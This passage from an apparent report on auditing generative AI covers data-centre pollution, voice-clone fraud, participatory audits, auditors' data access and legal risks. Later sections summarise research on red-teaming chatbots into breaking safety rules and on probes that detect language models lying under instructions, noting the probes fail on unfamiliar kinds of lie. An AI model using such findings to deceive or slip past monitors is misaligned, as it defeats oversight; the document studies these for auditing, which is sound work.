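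A similar dispute followed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines power Colossus 2. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary had built and operated 27 turbines without the required permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) had already included images of the plant in February. Aerial photographs like these can be the only way to audit companies that disclose little.

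Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports alleged emissions of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Totals like these usually come from multiplying a turbine's emission rate by its output and running hours. They can be too high if turbines stand idle, and they don't show how much pollution reaches a particular street.

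Measurements of the air are few and conflicting. Contractors for the city of Memphis took samples on two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they tested for. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the contractors had not measured ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight. Later that summer, Time reported that University of Tennessee researchers had analysed satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near xAI's data centre were 79 percent higher than before the company arrived.

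Two days of samples can't show what the air is like over a year, and a satellite measures a whole column of air rather than the air at head height. A refinery and a gas power station also operate nearby. Fixed monitors upwind and downwind, running since before the turbines started, would have settled much of this argument.

These measurements don't show who became ill. Nitrogen oxides aggravate asthma and formaldehyde can cause cancer, so there is good reason to expect some harm if people breathe enough of either. But south-west Memphis had an unusually high estimated cancer risk before xAI came, and cancers take years to develop. Asthma would be quicker to study. Researchers could compare emergency visits for asthma before and after the turbines started, between downwind and upwind neighbourhoods, and between days when the turbines ran at high output and days when they were off.

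The local utility expected the first Colossus to need about a million gallons of water a day for cooling, from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. Meter readings would show how much the site actually uses, and test wells would show whether the aquifer's water level is falling.

Neighbours of the Memphis site have filed a federal class action (Akers, September 2026, *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center*). On 19 October, a judge in the Southaven case rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to have the suit dismissed on constitutional grounds. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that xAI's own attempt to end the case also failed. These rulings let the case proceed but don't decide whether xAI broke the law. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that campaigns against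 such projects, already calls the pollution illegal in the title of *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* (Rushing, 2026).

### Fraud by cloned voices and faces

Auditors can easily show that voice-cloning tools are open to abuse. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, examined six of them in 2025 and found that four did little to check whether the speaker had agreed to be cloned. Finding the people who lost money is harder. In the best-known case, an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million in early 2024 after joining a video call with faked colleagues.

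The FBI put reported losses from internet crime in 2025 at nearly $21 billion. For the first time, it also reported separately on complaints that mentioned AI, which numbered about 22,000 and involved losses of about $893 million, or 4 percent of the total. Most of that money went to investment scams, which may involve a faked video of a celebrity or just a sales pitch written by a chatbot, so the $893 million can't be read as losses from cloned voices and faces alone.

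The figure could also overstate or understate AI fraud. A grandmother who sends bail money to a caller who sounds like her grandson may never suspect a cloned voice, and many victims don't report the crime. Others may blame AI for a call that a human impostor made. Criminals were running this scam long before voice cloning, so some victims would have lost the money anyway.

A widely quoted forecast by the consultancy Deloitte is even less useful, because it doesn't isolate the losses that AI causes. Deloitte predicts that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, but the starting figure is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023.

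Banks and police could improve the figures by recording how the criminal first made contact and keeping any audio or video. Investigators could then check a random sample for signs of cloning and compare victims' losses in cases with and without it.

### What an audit of the whole supply chain would examine

Marsh calls for "end-to-end" audits that follow an AI product from its raw materials and labour to its effects on the public. For a chatbot or voice generator, the auditor would need:

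- contracts with every labelling company and subcontractor, with workers' pay, hours, medical care and time spent on violent material;
- fuel, water and running-hour records for each data centre, with permits, exhaust tests and readings from neighbourhood monitors;
- business customers' records of which tasks they automated and when, matched to hiring and pay;
- reports of fraud involving cloned voices or faces, and the checks that the developer made before allowing each clone.

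No single authority can compel companies to provide evidence on all of these harms. Air regulators can demand emissions tests as a condition of a permit, and the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue when regulators don't act. Labour inspectors in Kenya can enter a labelling office there but have little power over its client in California. Courts can order companies to hand over documents, though only those relevant to the case and often years after the harm.

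Marsh suggests the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive as a way to address labour abuses abroad. It requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm among their suppliers and to act on it. However, in December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to very large companies, drop the EU-wide rules on suing for damages and delay compliance until July 2029. The directive gives Kenyan data workers little help before that date.

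Measuring lost income requires a different power, because a developer doesn't know whom its customers decided not to hire. A national statistics office can ask employers about their use of AI and link the answers to payroll and tax records without publishing anyone's details. Statistics Denmark has already done much of this with Humlum and Vestergaard. Repeating this every year, with data on AI agents, would show whether effects on young workers begin to appear.

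## How do affected people take part in audits?

A data worker, a data centre's neighbour or a woman shown in a fake picture may know about harms that an auditor wouldn't think to look for. Affected people can take part in an audit by flagging a single bad answer, judging answers that someone else collected or deciding what to investigate. In most of the work on generative AI so far, they have tested or judged outputs while researchers or companies decided nearly everything else. There is fair evidence that they judge harm to their own group differently from outsiders and catch mistakes that software misses. The main studies don't show whether affected people find harms that professional auditors would miss, because none gave both groups the same system and the same amount of time.

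### From flagging an answer to running the audit

Forms of participation differ in how much affected people decide:

| Form | Affected people decide | Others still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a bad output | Whether an answer is worth reporting | Whether anyone reads the report |
| Testing in a public exercise | What to type | The system, the rules and what counts as a success |
| Judging results | Whether an output is harmful, and sometimes why | Which outputs they see |
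| Choosing the questions | Which harms to look for | Often the system, the method and the use of the results |
| Owning the audit | All of this, and what to demand afterwards | Whether to give access and whether to comply |

The simplest way to take part is to report problems, as users did in OpenAI's feedback contest for ChatGPT, which began in 2022. They submitted problematic answers and the company decided what to do with them. Participants do more in public exercises. In 2021 Twitter held a "bias bounty", a contest that rewards people for finding bias, as software companies reward them for finding security flaws. Entrants examined the software that cropped photographs on the site, and the winner showed that it favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned.

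The best-known exercise for chatbots took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI, and got some of the chatbots to break their safety rules and give instructions for illicit activities. The organisers set the challenges, and participants didn't need to have been harmed by a chatbot.

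The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's results depend on its members, their instructions and the number of rounds, and that finding nothing doesn't show that the risk is low. Members of Queer in AI, a network of queer researchers, questioned who owned bias bounties, what the rewards encouraged and whether bounties worked at all, at a workshop that the network wrote up in 2023.

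Affected people can choose the questions an audit asks without running tests themselves. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system in which members of a community donate their real chatbot conversations and record what they wanted and whether they got it. The community can then analyse the conversations to answer its own questions. For example, a tenants' group could check whether chatbots had given its members the wrong deadlines for appeals.

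### How a user's hunch becomes a usable report

People who sense that something is wrong with an output often struggle to explain it. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website to help them, after working with 11 ordinary users and interviewing seven people who develop generative AI. It deals with image generators and takes the user through five steps:

1. Compare the pictures from two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality.
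2. Reflect on who could be hurt, drawing on personal experience. The site offers examples from expert audits and shows which topics other users have neglected.
3. Report what the pictures show, why that could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. The user can tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity.
4. Discuss the report with other users in a forum.
5. Verify other people's reports by saying whether they are clear and whether the reason for concern makes sense.

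In one study, 45 students at a US university used the site to audit Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They did most of the testing in a single 40-minute session and could then use the forum for three weeks. They filed 164 reports, 74 percent of which compared prompts, and 17 students posted 62 comments. The researchers then had 84 crowdworkers verify the reports. On average, about 80 percent of those who checked a report could see why its author found the output harmful.

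Ten professional evaluators of generative AI then read the results. They said they could act on the explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom, and would give more weight to reports about the author's own identity. They also said comments expressing surprise or disagreement would help them set priorities. Several wanted a severity rating. Dozens of reports were too unclear to interpret. The reports looked useful to the evaluators, but they were imagining how they would use reports on a product that wasn't theirs. The study doesn't show that anyone fixed a model because of the reports.

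Guidance also influenced what the students looked for. Those who read more of the worked examples filed more reports per prompt, but many of these were variations on the examples. Race and gender made up 69 percent of the tags for affected groups.

AI assistance has a similar drawback. Park and colleagues had 71 students attack a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without; about half started with the help. The AI suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The average student's success rate was 4.0 percent without the AI and 14.2 percent with it. The AI also helped individuals try more kinds of attack, but the group as a whole covered every kind of attack and every type of failure even without it.

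The AI replaced some of the students' judgement. They submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although only 51 counted as successful attacks, and the students entered the same type of failure as the AI in 264 of those 275. Some complained about false alarms, but few corrected them in the record. An auditor who wants people's own judgement should therefore ask for it before showing them the AI's.

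Both studies used students in place of ordinary users. Deng and colleagues chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version of the tool, but their study therefore provides little evidence of what those communities would add.

### What people look for when they choose the harms

Queer in AI gave affected people more say in a workshop at a European AI conference in 2025. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, reported the results. Sixteen queer participants split into four groups, and each group spent 30 minutes on one scenario:

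- a therapy chatbot for queer young people;
- a free chatbot that uses what people tell it to choose advertisements;
- a filter that removes sexually explicit images from social media;
- the work of labelling hateful text to train such filters.

Participants used a worksheet to sort harms into four categories (content, conduct, contact and contract) and trace each one to a stage of development. For the therapy chatbot, a content harm would be a reply that treats being queer as an illness. Participants also worried that companies would offer untested software to people in crisis (conduct), that the chatbot would replace professional care (contact) and that its privacy terms would be too hard to understand (contract). Scoring only the chatbot's replies would miss most of these harms. But participants acknowledged that a young person who can't safely see a supportive therapist may be better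 off with the chatbot than with nothing.

In all four scenarios, the groups traced harms to problem definition and data collection, which come before model training. The group that examined the image filter asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and by whose standards. The group that examined labelling pointed out that annotators unfamiliar with queer culture could mark images of drag performances as harmful, and the filter would then learn to remove them.

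The agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it seems. The worksheet took everyone through the same stages and asked, for example, who had decided that the problem needed solving, and Pranav and colleagues accept that this may have led the groups to similar answers. The participants also all had technical backgrounds in AI, and people without that training might notice different things. They examined types of system rather than actual products, so they didn't identify faults that a particular company could correct. The workshop also didn't include an ordinary audit of the same systems for comparison, so its results can't show that the method finds problems that an ordinary audit would miss. They do show that people with no training in auditing can produce a detailed list of concerns in half an hour.

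For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 22 public school teachers in Hawai'i what an audit should look for and what tools they would need. The state requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. Fifteen of the teachers already used AI in their work. Each teacher attended one of four design workshops in March 2025, which did not produce a completed audit.

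The teachers worried about five kinds of cultural error: invented facts, shallow references, a Western view of history, a lack of diversity, and the treatment of Hawaiian culture as something from the past. When one teacher asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year, it mixed up two about the hero Māui. Teachers in two workshops noticed that generated pictures of a Hawaiian classroom showed only Polynesian-looking children, although the islands' schools are much more mixed.

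Teachers in one workshop wanted a tool that would show who had written a source and who had taught that person, an idea that would be hard for an outsider to anticipate. An ordinary fact-checker compares an answer with a correct version, but Hawaiian stories and proverbs vary with the person who tells them. An auditor who marked each answer right or wrong would be applying a standard that these teachers don't use.

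Workshop participants also disagreed with one another. Most found a generated maths puzzle about pineapple picking offensive, because pineapple plantations played a part in Hawai'i's colonisation, but some saw no bias in it. The workshops also differed on who should run an auditing system. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

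### Audits in partnership with community groups

The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, has completed audits with organisations that represent affected people. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, sets out its method in nine steps. In the six planning steps, auditors and the community choose a system, study its context, map the people involved, check what data they can legally get, build alliances and design the method. They then collect data, analyse it and make recommendations. Eticas advises them to decide early how they want to use the findings, such as in a lawsuit or a campaign for a new policy, so that the audit produces the evidence they will need.

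In one completed audit, Eticas examined RisCanvi, software that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Almost no data on it was public, so Eticas combined interviews with a statistical analysis of substitute data. Iridia, an organisation that defends prisoners' rights, helped find people to interview, gain their trust and conduct the interviews. The audit found two problems that a test of the software's accuracy would not have revealed. The people most affected by the scores knew the least about the system, and prison staff said they didn't know how it worked and didn't feel able to contradict its estimates. The staff's reluctance matters because human review is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

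Eticas audited facial recognition software that the insurer Zurich used in Spain to estimate a customer's age, weight and smoking status and to price life insurance. Cedown Jerez, which supports people with Down syndrome, recruited participants who donated their data for testing. For a study of ride-hailing prices that was still under way in January 2025, a Roma organisation supplied a map of settlements that official records don't show. Affected people can also use their right under EU law to ask a company for a copy of their data, and an auditor can combine the copies that many people obtain.

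None of these systems is generative, though the method would suit a benefit office's chatbot just as well. Community organisations provided trust, contacts and local knowledge, but there is little sign that prisoners or people with Down syndrome chose the questions or decided how to use the results. Workers had more control in the Data Workers' Inquiry, where they chose the questions and interviewed their colleagues.

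### Do affected people find harms that experts miss?

Advocates of participation often say that affected people find harms that professional auditors miss. To test this, researchers would give both groups the same product, instructions and number of hours. Judges would then confirm each harm without knowing which group had found it. The test would also need a second team of professionals, because any extra team will find something new. If the affected people and the second professional team each added six harms to the first team's list, the gain would have come from extra effort and not from experience of harm.

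In *STAR* (2024), members of each demographic group carried out half of the attacks aimed at that group, and outsiders carried out the other half. This compares members with outsiders, but not with professional auditors. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites evidence that members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. That evidence doesn't show whether members also find harmful outputs that others overlook.

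Several other studies compare affected people's judgments with those of software. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), 130 disabled people rated comments from social media and other accounts of abuse. They gave the ableist comments an average toxicity of 7.07 on a ten-point scale, while three commercial classifiers averaged 2.46. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because some classifiers estimate how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, not how toxic it is. On a separate scale for ableism, three of the four language models tested gave higher scores than disabled people did, especially to harmless comments. An auditor who relied on such software could therefore miss abuse and flag harmless comments.

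Affected people can also write the scoring rules. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people what a picture of an object from their own culture had to show correctly. Ten were blind or had low vision and lived in the UK, and the others came from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The blind participants insisted, for instance, that a guide cane must not look like a walking stick.

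The researchers then had GPT-4o write its own rules. Its rules for a braille notetaker, an electronic device that blind people read by touch, included "a display for visual feedback". Its rules for a traditional Kerala saree overlapped substantially with the participants'. This suggests that participation adds most on subjects where models are unreliable, though an expert on braille equipment would presumably have caught the mistake too.

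Automatic scoring can lose some of what participants contributed. When a researcher applied the participants' rules to 50 generated pictures of a Kerala racing boat, none passed. GPT-4o applied the same rules and passed 17 percent.

The Hawai'i workshops allow a smaller, unplanned comparison between participants. Teachers in one workshop had never heard of the carved bamboo stamp that a generated picture misrepresented. In another, a Native Hawaiian teacher rejected such pictures at once and said many teachers new to the islands would use them "without thinking twice". Local knowledge clearly helped here, and teaching in Hawai'i was not enough on its own.

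For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play invented people of different races, genders and political views and make everyday choices. They collected 506 cases in which the choices differed between groups. Then 500 US crowdworkers compared pairs drawn from 306 of the cases and picked the one in each pair that more urgently needed review.

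The crowdworkers favoured cases with high stakes or wide relevance, and cases in which every invented member of a group made the same choice. They cared less about the size of the gap between groups. Some noticed problems that would have ranked low by gap size. One objected that the model made Native Americans seem less sociable than Hispanic people in a scenario about a fishing tournament.

But the crowdworkers also accepted stereotypes. In one scenario, the model's female characters were more likely than its male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One crowdworker complained that this made women look too fearful, and another thought it realistic. The researchers recruited crowdworkers from the general public and did not match them to the groups in each case, so the result doesn't show how women would judge the siren or how Native Americans would judge the tournament.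 It does show that asking more people doesn't make up for failing to ask members of the groups concerned.

### Pay and distress

Participants do work that the final reports don't show. The students who used WeAudit tried five sets of prompts for each report they filed, and some who filed few reports wrote ones that the professionals found especially valuable. Paying per report would therefore penalise careful people. An hourly rate is fairer, although one professional worried that some people would only pretend to explore.

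Pay rates can also be very uneven. Johnson and colleagues paid participants in the UK £75 and those in India 500 rupees (less than £5) for the same kind of workshop. Wages differ between the two countries, but the Indian participants' rules were just as useful to the researchers. In Hawai'i, teachers received a $40 gift card for an hour, but the bigger burden would come later, because they already feel they have to double-check every AI answer. Zhao and colleagues propose a shared database of reports so that teachers wouldn't each have to start from nothing.

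People who look for hateful output have to read it, and sometimes write prompts to provoke it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* notes that researchers have hardly studied how this work affects them psychologically. The Queer in AI group that discussed labelling warned that queer workers face a particular strain when they read homophobic text all day, and that those in countries that criminalise queer people can't safely explain why they are distressed.

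Auditors can reduce the burden by asking people to write scoring rules instead of reading thousands of outputs, or by letting them choose their tasks. Of the nine students who commented most on WeAudit's forum, seven had filed only one or two reports, and several said they enjoyed the discussion more. AI can do some of the reading, but this risks the uncritical agreement that Park and colleagues found. Auditing can also be enjoyable. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes teenagers laughing together as they exposed an AI system's mistakes.

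### Volunteers who aren't typical

Sixteen people at an AI conference can't speak for queer people in general, and the hackers at DEF CON weren't representative of chatbot users. Even one volunteer can show that a harm exists, but thousands can't show how common it is, because they aren't a random sample. An auditor can ask volunteers what to look for and then measure how often it occurs in a random sample of conversations.

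Volunteers' disagreements are harder to handle because the usual solution is a vote. On WeAudit, most of the crowdworkers failed to understand a few reports that made sense to every member of the research team. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from people in groups with few members among the crowdworkers, in which case the vote overruled people the audit was meant to hear from.

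Johnson and colleagues' participants disagreed about a third of the pictures they saw. The researchers left disputed points out of their rules, such as whether a guide cane can have red reflective tape. That made the rules easier to apply but removed a real difference of opinion. *STAR* sends disagreements to an arbitrator, whom its researchers choose for relevant expertise or membership of the group concerned. An auditor can also publish both views and the score under each.

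### Participation without power

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a system like WeAudit lets users report problems but leaves the company's staff to decide which ones to fix. Several of the professionals they interviewed said they would prioritize reports that surprised other users, and one explained that such problems could attract media attention. Prioritizing these reports would protect the company's reputation, but it could mean that familiar stereotypes are addressed last because users don't find them surprising.

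The teenagers in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* wanted their reports to reach the people who had built the system, and were both hopeful and worried about what would happen to the reports. Cha points out that many projects consult communities while designing a tool but don't go back to them after its release, so participants have no chance to check whether the product reflects what they said.

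One response is to keep the audit outside the company's control. Zhao and colleagues suggest a browser extension that works with several chatbots and stores its reports locally, under the community's control. This also addresses the teachers' fear that outsiders would misuse cultural material. Deng and colleagues point to Turkopticon, a website where crowdworkers review the people who hire them, as an example of collective action that doesn't need a company's invitation.

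A company can more easily ignore an independent audit that it never asked for, so Eticas's advice to plan the lawsuit or campaign before collecting data is important. A group that works with a company can instead agree on terms before the audit starts. Tenants who audit a benefit office's chatbot, for example, could insist that the office answer every confirmed error by a fixed date, and keep the right to publish the errors if it doesn't. Any tenant who had already lost money would still need a separate way to claim it back.

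## What can outside auditors see, and who checks the auditors?

Outside auditors can usually see only what an AI system produces. This can show that a chatbot gives tenants the wrong appeal deadline, but not how many tenants received the answer or whether the company knew. An auditor the company hires may see much more, but the company chooses the auditor, agrees on the questions and often has a say in what the public can read. Six large US companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The reported commitments focus on models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways. They don't mention discrimination, fake nudes or dangerous advice to suicidal users.

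### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can help reveal | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers to the auditor's own prompts | Wrong legal advice, gaps between paired CVs, dangerous replies to an invented teenager | How many real people get such answers |
| Model internals | The numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, or the model itself | Deception, or dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts don't trigger | Whether anyone encounters them |
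| Training data | The text, images and labels the model learned from | Abuse images, private records, sources of stereotypes | How often the model reproduces them |
| Usage logs | Real conversations, with dates | How many users received a dangerous reply | What happened to them afterwards |
| Company documents | Test results, complaints, contracts, staff messages | What managers knew, what labellers earned | Anything nobody wrote down |

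More access to a model's internals doesn't always help an auditor find harm. Contractors who examined pymetrics' code found safeguards against racial gaps, but only records of real applications revealed the gaps that remained.

Outsiders could answer many of the open questions about chatbots with usage logs, but they rarely get them. Companies have good reason to hesitate, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Disclosure is still possible under strict conditions. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, despite its privacy objections. Researchers who study self-harm have no similar power to compel disclosure.

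*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says that AI developers often treat documentation as slow and optional. Even an auditor with full access to the files may be unable to find out where a dataset came from or who checked it, because nobody kept a record.

### How much access does an audit need?

Some researchers consider a model's outputs a sufficient starting point, while others argue that no rigorous audit can rely on them alone. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this experimentally. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and varied how much of the target model a probe could see, how many queries it could use ("data") and how large the probe was ("compute"). They scored each combination and looked for ones that performed equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries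 does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

The first task was to measure unfairness in 1,650 small classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two classes. The probe had to estimate this gap:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs, and an auditor could estimate the gap without any probe. The apparent value of computing power may therefore partly reflect the study's method.

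The second task was to catch a developer who cheats. When the auditor sent a query, the dishonest developer returned the model's response to a similar input, chosen so that the answer flipped. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, with 0.5 equal to guessing and 1 perfect. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Access to the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the question and the answer, helped further, with the layer nearest the output adding another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

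In the third task, the probes had to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and got wrong a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The same kind of score, averaged across models, came out roughly as follows:

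| | Without hidden layers | With one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| **100 transcripts** | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| **3,000 transcripts** | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore improved the score slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. From the reply text alone, the score was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model, and for Mistral's model more data could make up for the missing layers. An access requirement based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

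The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model changes its usual answer under pressure, two of the models' probes did no better than guessing. More training data often made this worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one sort of lie. A company that shows an auditor an excellent lie detector should therefore have to say which kinds of lie the detector was tested on.

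The access an auditor should negotiate for depends on the question they want to answer. An auditor who wants to measure a gap between groups can accept access to outputs alone and ask for more queries. An auditor who suspects that the company is faking its answers can't rely on outputs alone, because no number of yes-or-no answers was enough in the experiment's second task. The auditor can get a partial, inexpensive defence by sending the same questions from ordinary customer accounts and comparing the replies, though the experiment didn't include this.

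Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five invented input features. Some of Goyal and colleagues' charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, a better result than a real auditor could expect. Most importantly for material harm, all three tasks concern properties of a model. A chatbot that tells a tenant she has sixty days when she has thirty is usually mistaken, not lying, and its hidden layers don't show whether she lost her benefit. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending the method to documents and logs from real use, which would bring it closer to showing whether people were harmed.

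### A right to data, and a refusal

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. For data that anyone can already see on the platform, such as public posts, researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, apply directly to the company. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests and are studying "systemic risks" in the EU. Access to non-public data requires approval from a national regulator.

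AlgorithmWatch tried the rule on public data while building a system to detect nudification tools on X, Meta's platforms and the app stores of Apple and Google. Marsh, who leads the organisation's technical research, describes X accounts that ranked such tools or ran competitions for credits to use them. Many had hundreds of followers and names that included terms like "Nudify". When AlgorithmWatch reported a post that invited readers to see a neighbour without clothes, X replied that the post broke no rules.

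In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch asked X for data. X refused, saying the application failed to show a connection with the systemic risks listed in the Act. That list includes gender-based violence and harm to minors, so the reason is hard to take seriously. Other researchers had received an identically worded refusal. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later wrote to individual staff members, but nobody answered.

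By contrast, Apple and Google gave access fairly easily, and early tests suggested that blatant nudification apps were hard to find in their stores. Meta offered an official tool with burdensome conditions, some of which made it harder to report the offending content. The comparison suggests that the law can work when a company cooperates, but researchers may learn least about the platforms that have the most to hide.

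In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act over researchers' access to public data, misleading "verified" badges and a poor archive of advertisements. Marsh called the fine positive but hesitant, given how long the violations had lasted. X has since challenged it in the EU's General Court. When Marsh wrote about the case after the Grok scandal, AlgorithmWatch still hadn't received a reply to its complaint.

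Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to use the rule on non-public data by applying to a national regulator, which checks their credentials and sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request, for example to protect trade secrets, but it can't dismiss the researcher with a standard reply. This is an improvement for university teams with time to spare, but it does less for a group like AlgorithmWatch that wants public posts quickly, because requests for public posts still go to the company.

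Neither rule would necessarily have given early warning of Grok's fake images. AlgorithmWatch had asked about accounts that promote nudification tools, six months before Grok gained its public editing feature. The Act also gives researchers no general right to access chatbot conversations, since these rules cover a chatbot only if it is part of a very large platform or is itself a very large search engine.

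### Closed accounts, lawsuits and visas

Auditors who have no right to data and no contract use ordinary accounts, so they are subject to the terms of service. These terms commonly ban automated collection and attempts to bypass safeguards, which many audits involve. The company can close the account halfway through the study. In a case that Christian Sandvig and other researchers brought, a federal court ruled in 2020 that breaking the terms isn't in itself a crime under the main US computer-crime law. But a company can still sue for breach of contract. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects beyond a daily limit.

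In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had broke its terms by collecting posts and had improperly obtained data from a commercial monitoring tool. It said the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 the judge, Charles Breyer, dismissed the case, writing that it was about punishing the defendants for their speech. X appealed. The ruling is encouraging for researchers, but it didn't establish that they may collect data however they like, and a small organisation can run out of money before it wins such a case.

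Auditors also face a political risk from the US government. In May 2025 it announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom it accuses of censoring Americans. That December, less than three weeks after the EU fined X, it barred five Europeans. They included Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining or deporting him. In January 2026 his organisation published its count of Grok's sexualised images. Nobody knows how many less prominent researchers have decided against starting an audit because of this risk.

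Some tests put the auditor at legal risk, whether or not the company objects to them. In many countries, anyone who makes an image generator produce child abuse material commits a serious crime, even if the purpose is to prove that the safeguards fail. In November 2025, the UK government announced a change to the law that would let authorised testers check whether AI models can produce this material.

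### The proposal for a safe harbour

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical "safe harbour" for people who test AI systems in good faith. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. Under the technical one, the company promises not to close their accounts for the same work. An independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies, so that the company couldn't reserve protection for friendly researchers.

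Companies have adopted the idea only in part. Longpre and colleagues reviewed developers' policies and found that the existing promises mostly protected people who look for security flaws, such as ways to steal data. People who test a chatbot for racial bias or advice on self-harm need the same protection, but many policies left unclear whether they were covered. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws, published standard wording that covers good-faith AI research, which developers can choose to use.

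Researchers also sought an exemption from the US copyright law that restricts bypassing technical locks, so that they could study bias and other harmful output from AI. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from terms of service and account closures, which an exemption wouldn't change. Unless legislators act, the companies will still decide whether to allow this research.

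A safe harbour would reduce the risk of doing black-box audits. It wouldn't give anyone logs or documents, and a promise by one company doesn't protect an auditor from a government or from another company.

### Who pays, and who sets the questions

Disputes over auditors' independence predate ChatGPT. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, drew on ten interviews and 152 questionnaires, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an AI audit. It recounts two disputes about hiring software. Pymetrics promoted an audit of its software as "third-party", and many researchers protested in an open letter because the firm had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Critics accused HireVue, another hiring firm, of misrepresenting the results of an audit it had commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. Anyone who wanted to read that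 audit report had to accept a confidentiality agreement.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of their main findings, and a system for checking auditors' competence. It also calls for companies to tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and for auditors to consider reports of real harm and involve the people most at risk. The last two recommendations matter most for material harm, because an auditor can be independent and still test only the model.

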